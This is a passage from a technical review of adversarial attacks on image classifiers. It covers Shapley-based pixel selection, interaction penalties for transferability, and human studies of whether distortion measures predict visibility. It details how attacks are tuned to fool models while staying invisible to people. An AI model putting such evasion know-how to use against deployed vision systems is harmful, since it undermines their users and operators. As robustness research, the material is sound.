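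The researchers compared the Shapley attack with the basic iterative method. The Shapley attack caused more errors on animal faces (73% versus 52%), human faces (98% versus 69%) and handwritten digits (60% versus 34%), but fewer on photographs of cats and dogs (89% versus 98%). They set the strength of both attacks by eye so that the changes looked about equally subtle, and did not measure distortion. For three of the four datasets, the basic iterative method had a strength of 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, so the comparison provides little evidence about faint perturbations. It also doesn't show whether Shapley values are better for choosing pixels than a score that takes less computation, because the researchers didn't test a version that selects pixels by gradient size.

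### Grouping changes by interaction

Wang, Lin and colleagues also looked for groups of changes that work together within a finished L2 perturbation. The reward is now the target class's score minus the correct class's score, and each player is a block of 4 × 4 pixels. A block outside the chosen set keeps its original colours.

Computing every combination is again impossible, so the method cuts each change into K equal pieces, small enough that the effect of each is close to its size times the gradient. One backward pass gives this product for every piece, and averaging over random sets of pieces of different sizes gives an estimate of the Shapley value. For the partners in the earlier example, the gradient is 0 until the perturbation is about half complete and 3 after that. The average gradient is therefore 1.5, and multiplying it by the change of 1 gives the correct credit.

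The result resembles the product of gradient and change that Carlini and Wagner use to rank pixels, but it averages the gradient over many partly finished perturbations. The credits still add up to the total reward, but they are not always exact Shapley values. If the reward were a²b and both changes were 1, each change would have a Shapley value of ½, but the approximation would give ⅔ to the first and ⅓ to the second.

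To measure how strongly the changes in a set S interact, Wang, Lin and colleagues treat the set as a single player and compare its credit with the sum of its members' separate credits:

I(S) = φ(S as one player) − Σ φᵢ

They interpret a positive result as cooperation and a negative one as conflict. Starting with single blocks, they merge four neighbours at a time if the absolute value of I is large enough, and repeat this until each group contains 64 blocks.

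This formula misses the simplest kind of cooperation. The two partners get a credit of 3 as a single player and 1.5 each as separate players, so their interaction is zero. It is also zero for the duplicates, and for any reward that comes only from single changes and pairs. If an attack worth 3 needs three changes, each gets a credit of 1, but two of them merged get 1.5 in total. The formula then gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which indicates conflict even though the attack needs both changes. For a smooth model, cutting the changes into more pieces also shrinks the estimated interactions towards zero, because the credits of a group and of its members then come from nearly the same partly finished perturbations.

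The groups did not match visible concepts. In one portrait, a single group covered the neck, the hair and other areas with no obvious meaning. This fits the earlier evidence about interference inside networks, where an attack can depend on features unrelated to either competing class. But the formula does not account for pairs, so a better measure might produce different groups.

Groups in adversarially trained models were more often in the foreground, meaning that more of their pixels lay on the object than on the background:

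| Pictures and training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary model | 64% | 69% | 63% |
| Birds, robust model | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Pascal VOC, ordinary model | 56% | 66% | 61% |
| Pascal VOC, robust model | 90% | 86% | 89% |

The robust models also had more groups whose main effect was to lower the correct class's score rather than raise the target's. The share of such groups was 15 to 25 percentage points higher in all six comparisons.

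Wang, Lin and colleagues see the foreground result as evidence that robust models focus on the object. The result may instead arise because the changes are larger there, since larger changes tend to interact more. Comparing the groups with the total perturbation in the foreground would separate these explanations. All the pictures were also cropped to the object, so we should expect a fairly high share in the foreground for any model.

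### Weaker interactions and better transfer

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had used a different definition in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020). It takes the joint credit of two changes and subtracts the credit that each would earn if the other were absent. The partners have an interaction of 3 − 0 − 0 = 3 and the duplicates have one of 3 − 3 − 3 = −3, so this definition distinguishes them.

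Averaged over all pairs, the interaction has a simple form:

average interaction = average of [ (effect of deleting change i) − (effect of change i alone) ] / (n − 1)

It therefore depends on the gap between the two simple scores that disagreed in the first example. If the gap is zero for every change, both scores give the same ranking. An attack with weak interactions may be easier to prune reliably, though none of these studies tested this.

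Wang, Ren and colleagues proposed that perturbations with strong interactions transfer poorly because they fit the surrogate model too closely. For small perturbations, the interaction between changes a and b is approximately δₐ · Hₐᵦ · δᵦ, where Hₐᵦ is how quickly the gradient for one change shifts as the other grows. Unlike a single-step attack, a multi-step attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can exploit these shifts. Wang, Ren and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that multi-step attacks produce larger interactions on average.

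To test the link between interactions and transfer, they built perturbations on two ResNets and tried them on two DenseNets, and vice versa. They varied the attack's settings, stopped every attack at the same L2 distance, and averaged the results over the test images for each setting. For every pair of models, transfer was lower where interactions were stronger. But the settings also affected how the perturbation was spread over the image, so the correlation alone does not show that interactions are the cause.

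Their Interaction-Reduced (IR) attack tests this more directly by subtracting a multiple of the average interaction from the loss. To save computation, it measures interactions between the cells of a 16 × 16 grid. Under the same limits of 16 brightness levels and 100 steps, it transferred much better than PGD. The success rate from DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4 rose from 37.6% to 63.0%, and most other model pairs gained more than 10 percentage points.

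However, the penalty does more than reduce interactions. Under the formula for the average, an attack can lower it by making each cell effective alone or by making the whole perturbation less dependent on any one cell. Either change could itself help the attack transfer. This may explain why perturbations built from the penalty alone, without the usual classification loss, still had moderate success on other models.

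Interaction strength did not fully predict how well different attacks transferred either. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the average interaction was 0.037 for an attack that favours gradients through the network's shortcuts and 0.270 for one that averages gradients over noisy copies. Yet their average success rates on six other models were nearly the same, at 72.3% and 72.5%. On the other three surrogates, the attack with weaker interactions did better on average, though only slightly on one of them.

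### Later tests of the link

The same group extended the theory in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They argue that twelve methods, including momentum and the feature-based attack FIA, reduce interactions. In their explanation, if the surrogate scores one wrong class well above the others, the attack pushes towards that class, but another model may have a different runner-up. When several wrong classes have similar scores, interactions are weaker and the attack mainly lowers the correct class's score, which is more likely to work on other models.

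The proofs apply to simplified versions of the twelve methods. They treat the loss as quadratic, assume that the perturbation barely changes which units are active, and mostly leave out the sign and clipping steps that L∞ attacks use. The supporting correlation test used 50 ImageNet images.

*Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2022), an independent study, found a less uniform pattern. It split attacked pictures into two halves by the strength of their interactions. For interactions measured with most of the picture visible, the half with higher values transferred better when the surrogate was ResNet-18, but worse when it was the vision transformer Swin-T. The study measured interactions between patches of the attacked picture, not between parts of the perturbation, so the ResNet-18 result does not directly contradict the earlier one. It started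 from only 50 pictures, so each half had at most 25, and a single picture could shift a half's success rate by four percentage points or more.

The IR attack's advantage largely disappeared in a later benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the IR attack fooled VGG-16 on 59.4% of pictures and Inception-v3 on 36.2%. The plain momentum method, which has no interaction penalty, fooled them on 57.9% and 37.4%.

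Wang, Ge and colleagues ran the attack for 10 steps and added momentum, whereas the original comparison with PGD used 100 steps and no momentum. If momentum weakens interactions, as the theory predicts, the penalty may have had less to improve. The shorter run may also have reduced the penalty's benefit. The benchmark therefore does not refute the correlation, but it gives an attacker little reason to add the penalty to a standard ten-step momentum attack.

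## Whether lower measured distortion means less visible change

A lower distortion score does not always mean that a change is harder to see. In one study, people could read only 3% of handwritten digits after edits to fewer than 5% of the pixels. In another, the attack whose images looked least real to people got the best score on a common measure of image realism. The measures are more reliable for comparing strengths of one attack than for comparing attacks that alter images in different ways.

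### Sixteen pixels or all of them

Suppose a greyscale image has 255 × 255 pixels. One attack turns 16 scattered pixels from black to white, changing each by 255 brightness levels. A second attack moves every pixel up or down by 4 levels. The total squared error is 1,040,400 in both cases (16 × 255² for the first and 255² × 4² for the second).

| Measure | 16 pixels changed by 255 levels | All 65,025 pixels changed by 4 levels |
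|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 65,025 |
| L1 | 4,080 | 260,100 |
| L2 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| L3 (cube root of the summed cubes) | 643 | 161 |
| L∞ | 255 | 4 |
| RMSD | 4 | 4 |

The first attack scores better on SSIM. If SSIM compares patches of 8 × 8 pixels, more than 98% of the patches contain none of the 16 changed pixels and score a perfect 1, so the average stays above 0.96. The second attack affects every patch, and in plain mid-grey areas, random changes of 4 levels lower SSIM to about 0.79. Switching measures can therefore reverse a ranking, as may have happened in part when the AIEF preprint moved from RMSD to SSIM.

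People probably notice the 16 pixels more easily. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes an experiment on the smallest changes people can detect. Pixel norms, SSIM and distances between network activations did not match people's judgments well, but the L3 norm came closest. In the example, L3 is four times as large for the 16 pixels as for the thin change. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, 2020) also cites earlier findings that sparse, high-intensity changes are noticeable.

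None of the norms in the table reflects that a white speck is harder to find in gravel than in a night sky.

### What people recognise at a fixed distance

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether a small distance guarantees that two pictures look alike. They asked 399 people in the United States to label 25 pictures each, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw pictures altered to fool only a network, and a third saw pictures at a similar distance from the originals but altered to mislead people as well.

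In the L0 test, the second group saw digits attacked with JSMA, which changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. The third group saw digits that one of the researchers had edited by hand, changing 4.5%. The L2 and L∞ tests used CIFAR-10 pictures. The last three columns show how often people chose the correct label.

| Distance | Participants | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
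|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A small distance is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for two pictures to look alike. The evidence that it isn't necessary comes from earlier work on rotated and shifted pictures. In the examples Sharif and colleagues reproduce, a slightly rotated or shifted picture still looks much like the original, although at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values have changed.

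The L2 and L∞ limits were high. An L2 distance of 6 on a CIFAR-10 picture equals an RMSD of about 28 brightness levels and is 11 times the distance GreedyFool needed in Li and colleagues' comparison. The results therefore provide little evidence about much fainter perturbations. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might make it impossible to mislead people, but it might also stop the attacks from working.

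The task also measured whether people could recognize the digits, not whether they could see the changes. A person can read a digit correctly while seeing obvious specks on it, so the 97% does not show that JSMA's changes were hidden.

SSIM carried information that L2 missed. In the L2 test, both altered groups saw pictures at the same distance from the originals. Accuracy was 89% in the group whose attack started from a picture with a high SSIM, and 57% in the group whose attack started from one with a low SSIM. But SSIM can fail badly on faces. When Sharif and colleagues replaced one actor's face with another's, the SSIM was 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for the original photograph with added noise.

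### What people notice in one second

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured visibility more directly. Online workers saw one picture for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another picture for one second, then judged whether the two pictures were the same. The study collected about 14,000 judgments of 2,800 pairs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When the two pictures were identical, workers called them different 4.1% of the time.

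The table shows each attack's success rate and how often viewers said the attacked picture looked different from the original. ReColorAdv changes a picture's colours. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the PPGD and LPA attacks to stay within a limit on LPIPS.

| Attack | Limit | Called different | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4 levels | 11% | 44.3% |
| L∞ | 8 levels | 39% | 55.7% |
| L2 | 1,200 | 12% | 59.0% |
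| L2 | 2,400 | 51% | 88.5% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.12 | 75% | 71.1% |
| PPGD | LPIPS 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| PPGD | LPIPS 1 | 25% | 91.8% |
| LPA | LPIPS 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |
| LPA | LPIPS 1 | 45% | 100% |

Within each attack, a looser limit made the changes more visible and more successful. Comparing success between attacks is harder because each attack targeted a different classifier, which had been trained to resist it.

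The L2 and L∞ rows are consistent with the earlier finding about L3. If the pictures were 224 × 224 pixels, an L2 limit of 2,400 allows an RMSD of up to 6.2 levels, while an L∞ limit of 8 allows up to 8. People still noticed the L2 attack more often, perhaps because it concentrates its changes in fewer places.

LPIPS matched these judgments well. The average LPIPS score for each attack, computed with the network AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed that attack. Even LPIPS computed with an untrained network matched the judgments better than L2 did. These are correlations between averages, so they do not show that LPIPS can predict which of two attacked pictures a person will notice.

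LPIPS is also less reliable when an attack targets it directly. At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, workers noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that changes people do not notice can reverse which of two pictures such a measure rates as closer to a third.

### Diffusion attacks and recolouring

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each person saw 50 real photographs and 50 pictures from one of six attacks, mixed together and shown one at a time. The victim model was a ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ attacks. The first three attacks in the table change colours, and the other three use diffusion models.

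| Attack | Success | Rating of attacked pictures | Rating of real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Fazlija and colleagues' criterion for calling an attack imperceptible was a gap reliably below 0.2, and the gap was far above that for all six attacks. Participants rated only pictures that had fooled the model. AdvPP's pictures looked the most real, but the attack failed on 92% of its attempts.

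Two of these attacks had done much better in earlier tests. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), workers saw a cAdv picture beside its original for three seconds and picked the cAdv picture as the realistic one 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Shaar and colleagues' eight participants judged 57% of DiffAttack's pictures to be original. The questions and viewing conditions differed, and an attack may also need to make larger changes to fool a robust model. A visibility figure therefore applies to an attack on a particular model, not to the method in general.

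Automatic measures matched people's ratings poorly in *SCOOTER*. The Fréchet distance between real and attacked pictures was lowest for NCF (147) and highest for AdvPP (1,865), the reverse of people's ratings. The number of pictures may explain part of this, because the Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets, and AdvPP succeeded on only about 240 pictures, compared with more than 2,700 for NCF.

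That cannot explain the weak results for measures that compare each picture with its original. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of these. For the best, TOPIQ, the correlation with people's ratings of single pictures was rarely above 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the six attacks. This is consistent with the 0.94 for LPIPS, because a measure can correctly rank very different attacks by average visibility but still rank pictures from the same attack poorly.

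### Tests with the same pixel limit

Attacks with the same L∞ limit can also differ greatly in how altered their pictures look to people. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that process pictures and text, all limited to 16 levels. Ten participants each saw 40 attacked pictures and selected the 20 that looked most altered. They selected 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, the study ranks the attacks but doesn't measure how often people would notice them unprompted.

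*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested an attack that uses a diffusion model's latent space to protect photographs of faces. Participants detected the change with 88.3% accuracy when the limit was 16 levels, but did no better than chance when it was 4. *AUV-Fusion* (2025), which also uses diffusion, showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of original and attacked pictures and reports that its changes were harder to spot than those of the other attacks it tested.

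Concentrated changes can be hard to see when the attack places and shapes them to be less visible. *IAP* (2025) confines the perturbation to a patch. In its user study, 28 participants with a background in machine learning each saw ten pairs of clean and attacked pictures from IAP and ten from another patch attack, MPGD. They identified the attacked picture 4.2% of the time for IAP and 94.5% for MPGD. They could also answer that both pictures looked clean, so a score far below 50% was possible. The result may not apply to scattered pixels, because a patch is a connected region.

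### Measuring colour as people see it

An attack can also minimise a measure designed around human vision. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) uses CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look. In the paper's example, random changes of up to 15 levels to a bright green square are visible in the green channel, but the same changes in the blue channel are not, even though L2 is identical.

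For each pixel, CIEDE2000 computes

ΔE = √( (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + ΔR )

where ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, colour strength and hue. The weights S come from large studies of human colour vision, and ΔR corrects for interactions between colour strength and hue. The weights play the part of the visibility costs c in the earlier example with four features.

Zhao and colleagues' faster attack, PerC-AL, alternates between two kinds of step. While the model still classifies the picture correctly, the attack changes the picture to make the target class more likely. Once the model is fooled, the attack reduces the colour distance until the model classifies the picture correctly again. Of the pictures that fooled the model, it keeps the one with the smallest colour distance.

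The table gives results for targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 pictures. The DDN attack minimises L2. The colour distance is the square root of the sum of ΔE² over all pixels.

| Attack | Success | L2 | L∞, in levels | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 2.51 | 1.59 | 318.0 |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 100% | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.4 |
| DDN | 100% | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.7 |
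| PerC-AL | 100% | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.1 |

PerC-AL's colour distance was half of DDN's, although its L2 was 38% higher and its largest change more than twice as large. People may not be able to see the difference. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the usual guide that a ΔE below 1 is imperceptible and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance. Dividing the colour distance by 299, the pictures' width in pixels, gives a typical ΔE of 0.37 for DDN and 0.19 for PerC-AL. Both are well below 1, though individual pixels can be far above these values.

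Zhao and colleagues expected a larger benefit when the attack must push the picture well past the decision boundary. When the wrong class had to lead by 40, DDN succeeded on 98.1% of pictures and PerC-AL on all of them. The average colour distance over successful attacks was 238 for DDN and 115 for PerC-AL. Zhao and colleagues thought PerC-AL's example pictures looked better, but did not test this with other viewers. They also note that their method does not work well in smooth areas with weak colours.

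### Hiding changes in fine detail

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents SSAH, an attack that confines changes to fine detail such as edges and textures. It uses a Haar wavelet to separate the picture's coarse structure from its detail, then penalises the total change in the coarse part. Extracting the coarse part amounts to replacing each block of 2 × 2 pixels with its average.

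If all four pixels in a block become 4 levels brighter, the penalty is 16. If two become 4 levels brighter and two become 4 levels darker, the average stays the same and the penalty is zero. A checkerboard of much stronger changes across a clear sky would also have a penalty of zero, so a low penalty cannot guarantee that a change is invisible.

To fool the model, SSAH makes the network's features for the attacked picture less like those of the original and more like those of the least similar picture in the same batch. It also puts less weight on each similarity as it nears its target, to avoid unnecessary changes. On ImageNet, this weighting reduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 5.83 to 4.63. Adding the penalty on coarse changes reduced it to 3.90, while the attack's success rate fell only from 98.56% to 98.01%.

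The next table compares SSAH with two other attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, where any wrong class counted as a success.

| Attack | Success | Reported L2 | Colour distance | Coarse change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's | 99.27% | 1.51 | 152.5 | 0.67 | 12.14 |
| PerC-AL | 98.78% | 4.35 | 90.6 | 1.59 | 11.56 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 1.81 | 124.3 | 0.06 | 3.90 |

Each attack scores lowest on the measure it was built to minimise. SSAH also has the lowest FID, which none of the attacks was built to minimise. But the table cannot establish which pictures look best, and Luo and colleagues did not ask people to judge them.

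Two details make the comparison less certain. Luo and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with a high-confidence setting, which probably increased its distortion. Their L2 figures also seem to be squared distances. On CIFAR-10, they report 1.91 for AutoAttack with a limit of 8 levels per value, but changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of only 1.74.

The penalty can lower the success rate much more when the attack is weaker. In a CIFAR-10 test with a setting that made SSAH stop sooner in pushing the features apart, the success rate fell from 82% without the penalty to 61% with the strongest penalty.

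### A fair curve of success against visibility

To show how much an attack's success rate falls when its changes are made less visible, researchers would have to run it at several strengths on the same model and plot the success rate over all attempts against how often people notice the change. Suppose that one attack fools the model on 900 of 1,000 pictures and people miss the change in 180 of those, while a second fools it on 80 of the 1,000 and people miss the change in 64. The first attack produces almost three times as many unnoticed adversarial pictures, but the second looks better if people rate only the successful pictures, because 80% of its successes go unnoticed compared with 20% of the first's.

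Viewer tests of a transfer attack should include the failed images, because the attacker cannot tell which images to discard, and a visible change in a failed image can still reveal the attack.

The test also needs unaltered pictures, since people sometimes report changes that are not there. Researchers should report how long people saw each picture, whether they saw the original beside it, and what they were told to look for. A separate group should label the attacked pictures, as in Sharif and colleagues' study, to rule out changes that make the picture show a different object or person.

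For an attack through an image generator, viewers should also rate pictures that the generator has encoded and decoded without the attack. The curve can then show how much of the visible change comes from reconstruction and how much from the attack.

A test of pruning needs two such curves, one for the pruned attack and one for the full attack at reduced strength. If people notice the pruned version less often at the same success rate, dropping features has made the change less visible. Dong and colleagues compared visibility at a 100% success rate when they tested GreedyFool's components, but they measured it with a machine detector instead of human viewers.
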